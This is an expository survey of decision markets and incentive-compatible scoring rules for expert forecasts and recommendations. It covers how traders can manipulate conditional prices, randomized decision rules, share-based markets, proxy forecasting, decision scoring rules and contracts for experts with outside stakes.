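Othman and Sandholm give an example in which option A is priced at 0.8 and option B at 0.2. A trader believes that A's price is right but that B's true chance of success is 0.75. If the trader honestly raises B to 0.75, the principal still takes A, the trades on B are void, and the trader earns nothing for correcting a large error. If the trader raises B to 0.81 instead, the principal takes B. The trader's expected profit is then 0.55² − 0.06² ≈ 0.30, and the principal has accepted a 0.75 chance of success when 0.8 was available.

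Under the quadratic scoring rule, this kind of exaggeration raises a trader's expected score whenever the market underestimates the worse action by more than the true gap between the two actions. In the example, the error is 55 percentage points and the gap is 5. The principal can therefore lose no more than the original pricing error, so the loss is small if the market is already fairly accurate.

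Othman and Sandholm prove that every scoring rule for the max rule is open to this kind of manipulation. Any strictly proper rule gives a trader a positive expected reward for correcting B's price, and a small overshoot past the truth reduces that reward only a little. If A is only slightly better than B, a trader can overshoot by just enough to get B chosen and keep most of the reward.

Chen and Kash point out that the manipulation is also safe, because the trader never changed A's price and so loses nothing if later trades lead the principal back to A. They also worry that the market could get stuck at the wrong prices. A later trader with the same beliefs could make a small profit by lowering B's price from 0.81 to just above 0.80. Lowering it further would switch the decision to A and void the trade, so the trader has no reason to make the correction the principal needs. A trader who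 also disagreed with the market about A might still move the prices.

The last trader before the market closes can more simply understate the better action. In the same example, the trader could report B honestly at 0.75 and cut A to 0.7. The principal would then take B, and the trader's expected profit would be 0.3025, slightly more than from exaggerating B. This is riskier for earlier traders, because if someone else restored A's price and the principal took A, they would lose an expected 0.01 on the false report.

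Chen and colleagues use this method in their example of the company choosing between solar and wind energy. Before the last trader arrives, the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The score for a forecast is twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

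An honest trader would cut solar's price to 1/3. The company would then choose wind, whose price the trader had not changed, so the trader would earn nothing. The trader can instead cut solar's price to 1/3 and claim that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, and the scores are as follows.

| Result of the solar investment | Trader's probability | Score of old forecast | Score of new forecast | Trader's profit |
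|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1/3 | 7/9 | 1/9 | −2/3 |
| Loss | 2/3 | 1/9 | 7/9 | +2/3 |

The expected profit is 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The trader has persuaded the company to choose solar and will make money if solar fails. An honest report about solar would have helped the company a great deal by changing its decision, but the trader would have earned nothing from it for the same reason.

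### Limiting the damage

Since they could not eliminate the incentive to exaggerate, Othman and Sandholm designed market makers (the automated systems that set prices and take the other side of trades) to keep it as small as possible. A market maker can do this through its choice of scoring rule, by punishing overstatement more heavily than it rewards the correction of understatement. An exponential curve, G(p) = eᵏᵖ with k a positive number, shows how that can work. A trader who raises B's price from r to p, when B's true chance is q, expects a profit of

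eᵏᵖ(1 − k(p − q)) − eᵏʳ(1 + k(q − r))

if the principal takes B. When the market has underpriced B, the subtracted term is positive, so the trade can pay only if p exceeds q by less than 1/k. With k = 10, exaggerating an underpriced action never pays if the other action is better by ten percentage points or more, however wrong the old price was.

The drawback is that traders have little reason to correct low forecasts. With k = 10, the reward for correcting a small error near 1 is about 22,000 times the reward for correcting an equally small error near 0. Protecting a principal against a five-point loss, as in Othman and Sandholm's example, would take k = 20, which would raise the ratio to about 485 million.

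A scoring rule of this kind also doesn't stop the last trader from understating the prospects of the better action. Under the max rule, that trader can report honestly on the action taken and collect the full reward for correcting its price. No change to the scoring formula can penalize the lie, because it is about an action whose trades the market will void.

Chen and Kash consider traders who expect the final prices to be right, whatever anyone reports now. Such traders also expect the principal to take the best action, so they do not expect to profit by steering the decision, and an ordinary strictly proper score is enough to make honest reporting their best strategy. But this confidence is hard to justify near the close, when the remaining traders can see that their own trades may determine the decision.

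Chen and Kash also suggest paying a trader the whole score of a new forecast without subtracting the score of the previous one. This restores the single-expert contract, so under Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule a trader who expects to be the last would report honestly. It also makes the market much more expensive, because the scores of successive traders no longer cancel. If ten traders each reported 0.8 for the best action, and were right, the sponsor would expect to pay 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. An ordinary market scoring rule would pay nothing to the nine who left the price where it was. Chen and Kash propose making the offer only occasionally, for example to one randomly chosen trader each day, so that the sponsor's cost grows with the number of offers, not the number of trades.

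All these remedies keep the max rule, under which the principal never takes the action with the lower forecast. A principal who sometimes took that action at random could check the expert's forecast for it. Chen and Kash proved that, with a single expert, a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever every action has some chance of being taken.

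## Honesty through random decisions, from 2011

A decision rule has full support if it gives every action a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts. With a suitable scoring rule, full support is enough to keep a single expert honest, but it is not enough for a market. Chen and Kash show why with an example in which a trader moves accurate prices away from their correct values.

The principal in the example chooses between two actions at random, in proportion to their forecast chances of success. If the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, the first action has 8 chances in 15 of being chosen and the second has 7. Chen and Kash pair this rule with a scoring rule under which a lone expert does best by being honest. But if 0.8 and 0.7 are market prices, a trader who agrees with both earns nothing by leaving them alone. Moving both to 0.75 cuts the expected score of the trader's own forecast from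 1.13 to 1.125. It also makes the principal more likely to take the worse action, which cuts the expected score that the trader pays for the old forecast from 1.13 to 1.12. The trader therefore expects to gain 0.005 by removing the information about which action is more likely to succeed, and later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to restore it.

Chen and Kash's payment rule does not work in a market because it scores each forecast using the action probabilities that forecast would have produced. In a market, the closing prices set the actual probabilities, so the rule uses the wrong ones for any earlier forecast. They left open whether a random decision rule could give traders good incentives. Later in 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that one could.

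### Dividing by the probability

In their market, the principal looks at the closing prices and settles on a probability for each action, say *a* for action A and *b* for action B. A random draw with those probabilities picks the action. Once the result is in, the principal scores the forecast for the action taken with any ordinary strictly proper rule, and divides the score by the probability which that action had. Write S(A) and S(B) for the expected ordinary scores of the two forecasts. The expected payment is then

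a × S(A)/a + b × S(B)/b = S(A) + S(B).

The probabilities cancel, so an expert's expected score is the same as if the principal were going to try both actions and add up the ordinary scores. The expert cannot change this expected score by influencing the decision.

In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant picks some questions more often, students will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant can divide each mark by the question's chance of selection. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

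In the earlier example, action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. Suppose the principal takes the action with the better forecast 98 per cent of the time and the other one 2 per cent of the time, so any score for the rare action is multiplied by 50. Under the quadratic score, an honest expert expects −0.25 for A and −0.1875 for B, or −0.4375 in total. An expert can still make the principal favour B by reporting 0.2 for A, a lie that raised the expert's expected score under the max rule. But the principal now tries A 2 per cent of the time anyway, and the penalty for the false report is then multiplied by 50, so the expected score for A falls to −0.34 and the total to −0.5275.

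In a market, the principal divides the scores of both the new forecast and the old one by the same probability. A trader who believes an action's chance is q and moves its price from r to p expects a profit of (r − q)² − (p − q)² on that action, whatever later traders do. In Othman and Sandholm's example, as retold by Chen and Kash, B is priced at 0.3 and a trader believes the price should be 0.75. Under the max rule, the trader earns nothing by correcting the price to 0.75, and about 0.20 by exaggerating to 0.81. With the division, the trader expects a profit of 0.2025 from the honest correction and 0.1989 from the exaggeration.

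For a trader who cares only about average profit, such a market is equivalent to separate prediction markets, one for each action. Many results about prediction markets therefore carry over, including that people who can trade more than once may gain by bluffing. Chen and colleagues (in 2014) add that the prices will eventually reflect everything the traders know, as long as what each trader knows about one action has no bearing on the others. They leave open what happens when it does, such as when a trader's evidence about the profits from solar energy is also evidence about the profits from wind.

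### Why every action needs a chance

A decision market needs full support to be strictly proper, whatever its payment formula. Traders cannot know the closing prices in advance, so a strictly proper market has to reward honesty at any closing prices. Suppose that for some closing prices the principal would never take B, and consider two traders who agree about everything except B's chance of success. If the market closes at those prices, B's result cannot affect either trader's payment, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. The same report is therefore best for both traders, but it cannot match both of their beliefs about B, so at least one of them has no strict incentive to be honest.

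The geometry of convex functions leads to the same conclusion. As with ordinary scoring rules, every strictly proper payment formula comes from a strictly convex function G, which here depends on the whole table of forecasts. Where the principal never takes B, the payment cannot depend on B's result, so G must have zero slope in the direction of B's forecast. A strictly convex curve has zero slope at one point at most, so with the other forecasts held fixed, the principal can rule out B for at most one value of B's forecast.

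That one point allows a small exception for a single expert. Suppose an expert who forecasts exactly 0.3 for B would get the same payment whether B succeeded or failed. The principal then doesn't need to test that forecast, and can rule B out on hearing it. Chen and colleagues prove that arbitrarily close to any such forecast there is another for which every action has some chance of being chosen, and they doubt that the exception has any practical use.

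*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the single-expert theorem from a much broader one. In its model, someone has private information and reports it, truthfully or not. Each possible report earns a reward whose expected value is a straight-line function of the true information. Honesty is optimal exactly when these lines are tangents to a convex function. The information could be a weather forecaster's beliefs or the amount a bidder would pay at an auction. When an expert advises a principal on a decision, the information is a table of probabilities with one row per action, and the expected payment is linear in its entries. Chen and Kash's formula then follows in a few lines of proof.

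The broader theorem also applies when a principal knows that an expert thinks only in whole percentages. Frongillo and Kash show that ruling out the beliefs in between allows no new kinds of scoring rule.

### The price of a small probability

The principal wants to take the worse action as rarely as possible, but the multiplier grows as the probability of taking it shrinks. Suppose the markets for A and B both open at 0.5, and a trader corrects B's price to 0.25. If the principal takes B, the trader receives 9.375 when it fails and loses 15.625 when it succeeds. The trader's expected profit is 0.0625, the same as in an ordinary prediction market on B, but the variance is 2.54 instead of 0.047.

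The principal's worst case is that traders push B's price to zero, the draw picks B, and B fails. The principal would then lose 12.5, compared with 0.25 in an ordinary market. The table gives the same calculations for other probabilities.

| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Multiplier on B's score | Standard deviation of the trader's profit | Principal's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
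| 50% | 37.5% | 2 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 47.5% | 10 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 49.5% | 50 | 1.59 | 12.5 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | 1,000 | 7.13 | 250 |

Lowering the probability from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point but makes the worst possible loss 20 times as large. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that the possible loss has no limit if a decision rule lets some action's probability come arbitrarily close to zero.

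They suggest that a principal start from a budget. After the market closes, the principal works out the most it could owe on each action before any multiplication, then divides that amount by the budget to get the smallest probability that keeps it within budget. The best action gets the remaining probability. In the example, the most the principal could owe on B is 0.1875, so it has to take B at least 1.9 per cent of the time with a budget of 10, and nearly 19 per cent with a budget of 1. Awkwardly, the more traders have corrected the price of a bad action, the more often the principal has to take it.

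Even a principal with plenty of money may not want to follow the draw, because by the time the market closes, the principal knows that A is better. If the draw picks B, following it halves the chance of success and means an expected payment of 3.125 to the trader. A principal who switched to A would owe the trader nothing, since nobody changed A's price. The 2011 paper gives the example of a manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers and has to risk hiring the slower one. It calls this "simply not credible behavior".

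Cheating would also be hard to detect. A principal who ran the 2 per cent draw honestly would still have about an even chance of making 34 decisions in a row without taking the worse action. But traders who suspect that the principal will always take the better action have the same incentives to lie as under the max rule.

Traders don't need to know the probabilities beforehand. They only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the principal will divide by the right probability. The principal must know the exact probabilities, and many organisations could not supply them. A board that promises to follow the market "in most cases" has no exact probability to divide by. Suppose it guesses 2 per cent for the worse action and multiplies by 50, when the real chance is 1 per cent. Forecasts about that action then count half as much as they should, and a trader with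 information about it again has a reason to make it look like the better one.

### Shares instead of scores

The trader in the example risks losing 15.625 for an expected profit of 0.0625, and the principal has to make sure that the trader could pay. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, propose selling shares instead. If the principal takes B with probability 2 per cent, a share in B's success pays $50 when the principal takes B and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. The buyer gets no refund if the principal takes A. When B's true chance of success is 0.25, the share is worth 0.02 × 0.25 × $50, or 25 cents, so its price can still serve as a forecast.

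Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect the same profit as under the divided scores. But buyers can never lose more than they paid. In one of their examples, two markets under the log score open at 0.5, and a trader buys two shares in the success of the first action and one in the failure of the second. This moves the forecast chances of success to 88 and 27 per cent. If the principal takes the second action 2 per cent of the time, the trader could lose about $31 under the divided scores, but only the $2.05 cost of the shares in the share version. The principal's largest possible loss rises from about $19 under the divided scores to $48 in the share version.

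The principal's loss has no ceiling. A trader can buy one share in an action's success and one in its failure for $1 in total, without changing the forecast. If the action has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen, this pair pays $50 when the principal takes it and nothing otherwise. Traders can buy as many pairs as they like, so the principal cannot set aside a sum that is certain to cover the winnings. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk for a fee, which would also let the principal choose smaller probabilities for bad actions.

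### Getting rid of the draw

Two other proposals let the principal always take the best action. They avoid the full-support theorem by changing what the experts forecast or what the experts know when they report.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have experts forecast a proxy instead of the outcome. For example, a company choosing between two product lines may have a noisy private signal about one of them, such as a market test, and ask the experts to forecast that signal. It can score their forecasts whichever product it launches, so they gain nothing by influencing the launch. The company then combines the forecasts with its signal and picks the product that looks better.

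The drawback is that experts earn less for what they know. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is right two times in three. An expert with a favourable signal and no other information should put the probability that the product will succeed at 2/3, but the probability that the company's signal will be favourable at only 5/9. Under the quadratic score, the expected profit from moving a price from 1/2 to 5/9 is one ninth of that from moving it to 2/3. The company also has to report its own signal truthfully. Wang and Pfeiffer assume it will, but it has some motive to misreport, since it pays less when the signal contradicts the experts.

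A principal with no signal can get one by giving an expert a share of the profits, or by paying two experts when they agree and penalizing them for agreeing blindly. Both methods fail if these experts collude with the forecasters.

York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, still use the real outcome but rely on the experts' uncertainty about one another's reports. A lender in a poor community asks several residents how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. The residents all report at the same time, so none of them knows who will get a loan. To each resident, every applicant has some chance of getting one, even though the lender's decision involves no randomness. The full-support theorem applies when honesty must be best whatever the others report, but York and colleagues require only that it be best on average, given what a resident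 knows when reporting.

Suppose the lender averages three reports and makes any loan with an average above 0.5. If two residents report 0.7 and 0.6, the applicant gets the loan as long as the third reports more than 0.2. The lender then pays the third resident by a scoring rule adjusted so that the expected score for an honest report is zero at 0.2 and positive above it. A resident who believes 0.4 expects to earn about 0.07 from the loan. One who believes 0.1 would expect to lose money on it and prefers that the lender refuse. So each resident wants the loan to go ahead exactly when an honest report would lead to it. The incentive to report honestly is strict if there is always some chance that the others' reports would secure the loan even without this resident's support.

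This works only while the lender can fund every good applicant. With money for only one loan, the lender must choose between applicants, and a resident can again gain by misreporting. In York and colleagues' example, the same resident puts the first applicant's chance of repaying at 0.4 and the second's at 0.85, while the average reports are 0.57 and 0.55. Reporting zero for the first applicant sends the loan to the second and raises the resident's expected payment from 0.07 to 0.17.

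For that case they borrow the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The lender pays each resident a fixed reward if the borrower repays, and charges each resident for any loss their report causes the others, as measured by the others' reports. Honesty is then strictly best if no single report carries too much weight and the residents think any combination of reports from the others is possible. For example, a lender who needs at least an 80 per cent chance of repayment must give every resident a weight below one fifth, which requires at least six residents. Neither mechanism would help in a public market, where the last trader has seen all the other forecasts.

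### An experiment with urns

All these designs assume that people will lie when it pays. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether they do. The principal is a computer program whose goal is to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 are black. The traders know what is in the urns and trade in two markets, one per urn, against an automated market maker. The principal then draws a ball from one urn, and the trades on the other urn are void.

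The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded nearly half the candidates for failing a test on the rules. The others traded for eight rounds and earned about $2.50 on average. In half the cases, the opening prices gave traders a reason to steer the principal towards the worse urn. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty.

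In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone. When the principal followed the higher price and manipulation was profitable, the combined pricing error in the two markets was 5.7 points higher than in a comparison group where the principal drew from both urns, whose error was about 33 points. When manipulation was not profitable, there was no significant difference. So people manipulated prices where theory predicts they would, but only a little. Over all rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.4 per cent in the comparison group.

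Another group faced a random rule that favoured the urn with the higher price. They manipulated about as much, with a pricing error 5.8 points above the comparison group's. The randomness also led the principal to choose the worse urn 40.2 per cent of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a principal does better by following the prices. That is fair for the rule they tested, but they do not describe dividing the payments by the probability of each draw, which is what removes the incentive to lie. Without that step, a trader can still profit by making a favourable draw more likely, and Chen and Kash had already warned that randomness alone "is not a panacea".

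In the second experiment, each of the 186 participants traded in the same markets as a live partner. The pricing error was 0.6 points lower when the principal followed the prices than when it chose an urn by a fair coin toss. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. The data are therefore too imprecise to establish Teschner and colleagues' claim that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

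The habit of trading towards the truth may also be strong. Teschner and colleagues knew how to manipulate these markets, but report that they were still tempted to trade honestly during their own trial runs. Traders can be less restrained when cash prizes are at stake. The American Civics Exchange, a market on political events, awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed deadline. In the first month, its operators found traders manipulating prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, so the operators switched to a random closing time.

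## Paying for recommendations instead of predictions, 2009 to 2025

A principal who cannot trust conditional forecasts and does not want to choose at random can ask for a recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company choosing between solar and wind energy ask one expert which to build and pay that expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then earns most when the company does, so the company can always follow the advice.

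If an action can only succeed or fail, a fixed payment on success works equally well. Suppose the expert gets $100 if the chosen action succeeds. An action with a 50% chance of success is then worth $50 to the expert, and one with a 25% chance is worth $25. The expert therefore has no reason to steer the principal to the worse action, as they did under symmetric scoring rules.

The bonus gives the expert no reason to reveal the probability of success, which a company may need to know before it borrows money or hires staff. Economists and computer scientists have asked how much more information a principal can pay an expert to reveal without giving the expert a reason to recommend a worse option.

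### Which principals can get good advice

In Chen and colleagues' model, the expert names an action and forecasts its outcome. The principal takes the action and pays the expert according to the forecast and the actual outcome. Chen and colleagues call the payment formula a recommendation rule if it always leads the expert to name an action the principal likes best.

Whether such a rule exists depends on how the principal ranks probability distributions over outcomes. As with an ordinary scoring rule, the most an expert can expect to earn from recommending an action is a convex function of that action's true outcome probabilities. The expert recommends the action for which this function is highest. Apart from a technical condition at the edges, a recommendation rule therefore exists exactly when some convex function has a higher value at one distribution than at another whenever the principal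 strictly prefers the first. The principal can build the rule from that function's tangents.

A principal who maximises expected value passes this test, because a straight line counts as convex. So does a risk-averse principal who maximises expected utility, valuing a second million dollars less than the first.

A sports league that wants close matches fails the test. Suppose it can schedule one of three matches, in which the home side's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and it prefers 0.5. A convex function's value at 0.5 is at most the average of its values at 0.3 and 0.7. The expert can therefore expect to earn at least as much from at least one of the lopsided matches as from the even one, whatever formula the league uses.

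If the function is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict incentive to forecast the recommended action's outcome honestly. A principal who only cares about success or failure can use the square of the success probability, which gives Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule. Chen and colleagues left open whether honest forecasts were possible for other kinds of preferences. They turned out to be impossible for a principal who maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes.

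### Only the expected utility

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) study formulas for paying an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. An honest report names an action that the expert believes has the highest expected utility for the principal, and gives the expert's own probabilities for its outcomes. A decision scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the expert believes, no report has a higher expected payment than an honest one.

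The quadratic score doesn't meet this definition because it rewards the expert for recommending a predictable action. Paying mostly by results, with a small reward for accuracy, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a safe project returns 1 for certain, and a gamble returns 2 with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise, for a slightly better average of 1.02. The principal pays the expert the return plus one tenth of the quadratic score, using the version in which a correct forecast made with certainty scores 1. An expert who forecasts honestly then expects 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 from the safe project and 1.02 + 0.05 = 1.07 from the gamble, and so recommends the safe project because its result is easier to predict. A smaller reward for accuracy would fix this case, but not one in which the gamble's advantage was even smaller.

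Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward an expert for naming the best action and reporting its expected utility, but not for revealing anything else about that action's outcome.

- Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but an honest expert expects a higher payment from one of them. Now improve the other action very slightly. It becomes the better choice, yet the expert still earns more by recommending its rival. Under a proper rule, then, an honest expert's expected payment can depend only on the action's expected utility.
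- Next, suppose the expert recommends the right action and reports a false distribution with the correct average. Hold that report fixed, and vary the true distribution without changing its average. The expected payment for the report changes along a straight line. It can never exceed the payment for honesty, which stays constant, and it equals that payment at the point where the report is true. A straight line that touches a level ceiling partway along must run along the ceiling, so the false report pays as much as the truth.

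The second step requires the false report to give some probability to every outcome that can actually occur. A principal can still fine an expert if an outcome the expert called impossible occurs, since an honest expert would never have to pay. The theorem also excludes actions whose expected utility equals that of the best or worst possible outcome. Outside these exceptions, a firm can pay to learn that a project will earn $3 million on average, but it cannot strictly reward the expert for revealing the project's variance or its chance of earning nothing.

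The theorem covers rules that must work whatever the expert believes, including when two actions are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues rule out such near-ties by assuming the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. In their scheme, the principal pays the expert the utility obtained plus Δ times a strictly proper score that always lies between 0 and 1. Recommending a worse action would lower the expected utility part of the payment by more than Δ and raise the score part by at most Δ, so the expert recommends the best action. The expert also has a strict incentive to forecast that action's whole distribution of outcomes honestly.

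Boeken and colleagues think a principal could assume such a gap when deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. If the assumption is wrong, the expert may recommend a worse action, but the principal's expected loss is at most Δ. A cautious principal will choose a small Δ, which leaves the expert with little to gain from a careful forecast.

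### Selling the expert shares

Without a known gap, the payment can depend only on the expected utility *m* that the expert reports and the utility *u* that the principal obtains, and it must be a straight-line function of *u*. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives the example of a bad contract that pays in proportion to the exponential of *u*. An action worth 1 for certain would pay the expert e, or about 2.72. A coin toss between 0 and 1.9 would pay more on average, about 3.84, even though its average utility is only 0.95.

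When the principal has no private evidence, Oesterheld and Conitzer's characterisation says that the proper rules are exactly those of the form

payment = F(m) + F′(m) × (u − m),

where F is a convex function that never falls as *m* rises, and F′ is its slope. This is the tangent construction for ordinary scoring rules, with the expected utility in place of the probability. The condition that F never falls extends the one Othman and Sandholm found for the max rule. If F is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict incentive to report *m* honestly.

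The simplest choice is F(m) = m², whose slope is 2m. The payment becomes

m² + 2m(u − m) = 2mu − m².

If the recommended action's true expected utility is μ, the expected payment is μ² − (m − μ)², by the same algebra as for the asymmetric rule. An honest report therefore earns μ² on average, so the expert earns most by recommending the action with the highest μ, as long as expected utilities are positive. If *u* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula pays 2m − m² on success and −m² on failure, which is Othman and Sandholm's rule. Chen and Kash's television network used the same formula for more than two outcomes.

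Negative utilities reverse the incentive. If one action is expected to lose 1 and another 3, honest reports earn the expert 1 and 9, so the expert recommends the action with the larger loss. The principal can avoid this by setting the utility of the worst possible outcome to zero, or by using a function that always increases, such as F(m) = eᵐ.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe proper rules as ways of selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays $1 per unit of utility, and the price of the next share rises as the expert buys more. Under the formula 2mu − m², the next share costs half the number of shares the expert already holds. An expert who thinks the best project is worth 3 keeps buying until the price reaches $3. The expert then holds 6 shares, bought for $9 in total, and expects them to pay $18. The principal can infer the expected utility from the number of shares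 bought. Recommending a project worth only 2 would cut the expert's expected profit from $9 to $4. The principal can scale all these sums down without changing the incentives.

McCarthy conjectured that a principal must sell a contractor the whole business to motivate him fully. Here, any positive number of shares is enough to elicit the best recommendation, because the expert already has the information and can give advice without effort or expense.

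A principal with private evidence, such as the result of a market test, can ask an expert for a recommendation for each possible result. The principal can also reward a forecast of the test result with an ordinary quadratic score. The expert's advice cannot change that result, so the expert cannot use it to bring about an outcome that is easier to predict.

### Advice from several experts

Chen and colleagues did not settle how to divide the credit among several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the other experts' reports do not rule out any belief about the actions, an expert's payment must follow a proper decision scoring rule. Under such a rule, no expert may profit when the project fails. In a market for shares, an expert could sell shares received at the start but could not sell short (sell more shares than they hold and gain if the price falls).

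A prediction market pays traders for changing the forecast and, on average, pays nothing to those who agree with it. A recommendation scheme of this kind cannot do the same, because an expert must expect the same payment for any two pieces of evidence that leave the best action with the same expected utility, even if one completely changes which action is best and the other changes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay according to how valuable their information is likely to be, before anyone knows what it is.

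There is an exception when one expert's advice settles the decision. Suppose the first expert sometimes knows the best action for certain, and the principal always follows that expert's recommendation. The principal can then use the quadratic score to pay a second expert for forecasting the result, because the second expert cannot affect the choice. When the first expert has no recommendation, the principal has to follow the second expert and pay by a proper decision scoring rule instead.

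### When information costs money

If experts already know everything they need, a trillionth of the profit is enough to align their interests with the principal's. An expert who must first do research needs a share large enough to cover the cost of that research. Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal who doesn't know what research is possible or what it costs, and cannot check how much work an expert did.

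They measure a contract by its regret, which is the difference between what the principal would earn if it controlled the research and knew its cost, and what it earns after paying the experts. Suppose research would raise a company's expected profit by $100,000, and one expert gets a 10 per cent share. If the research costs $11,000, the expert won't do it, and the company loses a possible net gain of $89,000. With a 90 per cent share, the expert would do almost any worthwhile research, but the company would give up $90,000 even if the research were free. A half share limits the worst-case regret to $50,000.

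With *n* experts, the principal gets the best guarantee by giving each expert 1/(n + 1) of the profit and keeping the same fraction. The regret can then reach n/(n + 1) of the value of the information, or two thirds with two experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other contract achieves this bound, even if it also uses the experts' forecasts. With several experts, the guarantee applies only to the equilibrium that is best for the principal. When every expert's research is needed, each may do nothing because they expect the others to do nothing.

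Knowing something about the costs allows a better guarantee. Suppose two experts have access to the same information, every finding costs the same, and any set of findings either is worthless if one is missing or includes one that is redundant. The best contract gives one expert 40 per cent and the other 20 per cent, although they are identical, and limits the regret to 60 per cent. The larger share covers projects that need one expensive finding. If a project needs two, paying for both reduces the possible gain, so the principal loses less when the second expert declines to do the work.

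Fixed shares do not reward a forecast of the profit, but unlike the formula 2mu − m², they also do not reward experts for investigating questions that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4, and the firm would go ahead either way. Under the formula, finding out which it is raises an expert's expected payment from 3² = 9 to (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. Under a fixed share, the expected payment stays the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only contracts that elicit the best action without ever making an expert prefer irrelevant research to relevant research.

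An expert who shares in the profit also shares in any loss, and may withdraw after discovering bad news or be unable to pay. This problem does not arise if the principal can always abandon the project at no cost.

### Experts who can act or have a stake

A forecaster may be able to change the outcome directly. Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it never rewards a forecaster for an action that harms the principal. For example, an employee who thinks a product has a 60 per cent chance of launching on time has an expected quadratic score of −0.24 for an honest forecast, but can score 0 by sabotaging the launch and forecasting certain failure. A bonus of 1 for an on-time launch raises the expected payment for honesty to 0.36 and leaves the payment for sabotage at 0. If the employee works harder and raises the chance to 80 per cent, the expected payment for an honest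 forecast rises to 0.64.

The bonus works for the same reason as the bonus in the asymmetric rule. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the principal in Shi and colleagues' work has no decision to make and only observes the outcome and pays.

The bonus cancels out in a market, as it does in a decision market. If the price is 0.6, an employee who plans to sabotage the launch can move the price to zero and earn 0.36. Removing this incentive requires a separate stake in success for every trader, which helps explain why Shi and colleagues find that the principal's cost can grow in proportion to the number of forecasters.

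Other experts cannot affect the event but have a stake in the decision, like the weather forecaster in Boutilier's example. Suppose the forecaster receives $50 if the mayor's ceremony moves to the relative's hall. The mayor will book the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 40 per cent, and pays the forecaster $1,000 times a quadratic score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 per cent can report just over 40 per cent, which lowers the expected score payment by about $10 but secures the $50.

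Boutilier's compensation rule deducts that benefit from the forecaster's score. The mayor would take off $50 after booking the hall, so the forecaster would gain nothing by lying. The mayor can keep the 40 per cent threshold secret, as long as the forecaster trusts the mayor to make the deduction.

If the mayor underestimates the benefit and deducts only $40, the forecaster can still get $10 for lying. Lying is profitable only when the forecaster's true belief is between 30 and 40 per cent, because a bigger exaggeration would cost more than $10. Multiplying the score by $10,000 instead would narrow that range to about three percentage points. These lies also tend to do the mayor little harm, because they happen when the two venues are almost equally good.

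The forecaster may prefer to say nothing if the mayor would book the hall without a forecast. To guarantee participation, the mayor has to leave an honest forecaster at least as well off as under the forecaster's favourite decision. The smallest payment that does this and keeps honesty optimal is $50 if the ceremony is in the park and nothing if it is in the hall. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose stakes are small or whose interests already match the principal's.

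A principal who doesn't know the experts' stakes cannot calculate the deduction. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that in this case no finite budget can rule out manipulation whenever the decision depends at all on the experts' beliefs. Their example is a city that decides how much to spend on flood barriers by multiplying the experts' average probability of a hurricane by a fixed amount, ℓ. Some of the experts have ties to construction firms, and others own property that the barriers would devalue. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the largest distortion in spending that the city cannot prevent is

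(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is a limit on the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, and *n* is their number. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, but doubling ℓ quadruples it. A larger ℓ gives each expert more reason to lie and also makes each lie move the spending further. Adding experts reduces the distortion, though each one then receives less of the budget and has less reason to work on the forecast.

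Bribes are easier to guard against than private interests because somebody has to pay for them. If a construction firm gains *v* for each dollar the city spends, a budget above roughly *v* × ℓ²/n makes bribery unprofitable, and the experts report honestly.

### Who decides what counts as success?

Unlike the symmetric rules that Hudson prefers, all these payments for good results depend on the principal's measure of utility. If a principal could correctly write down its preferences over every outcome, it could train an AI system to maximise them directly and might not need a predictor.

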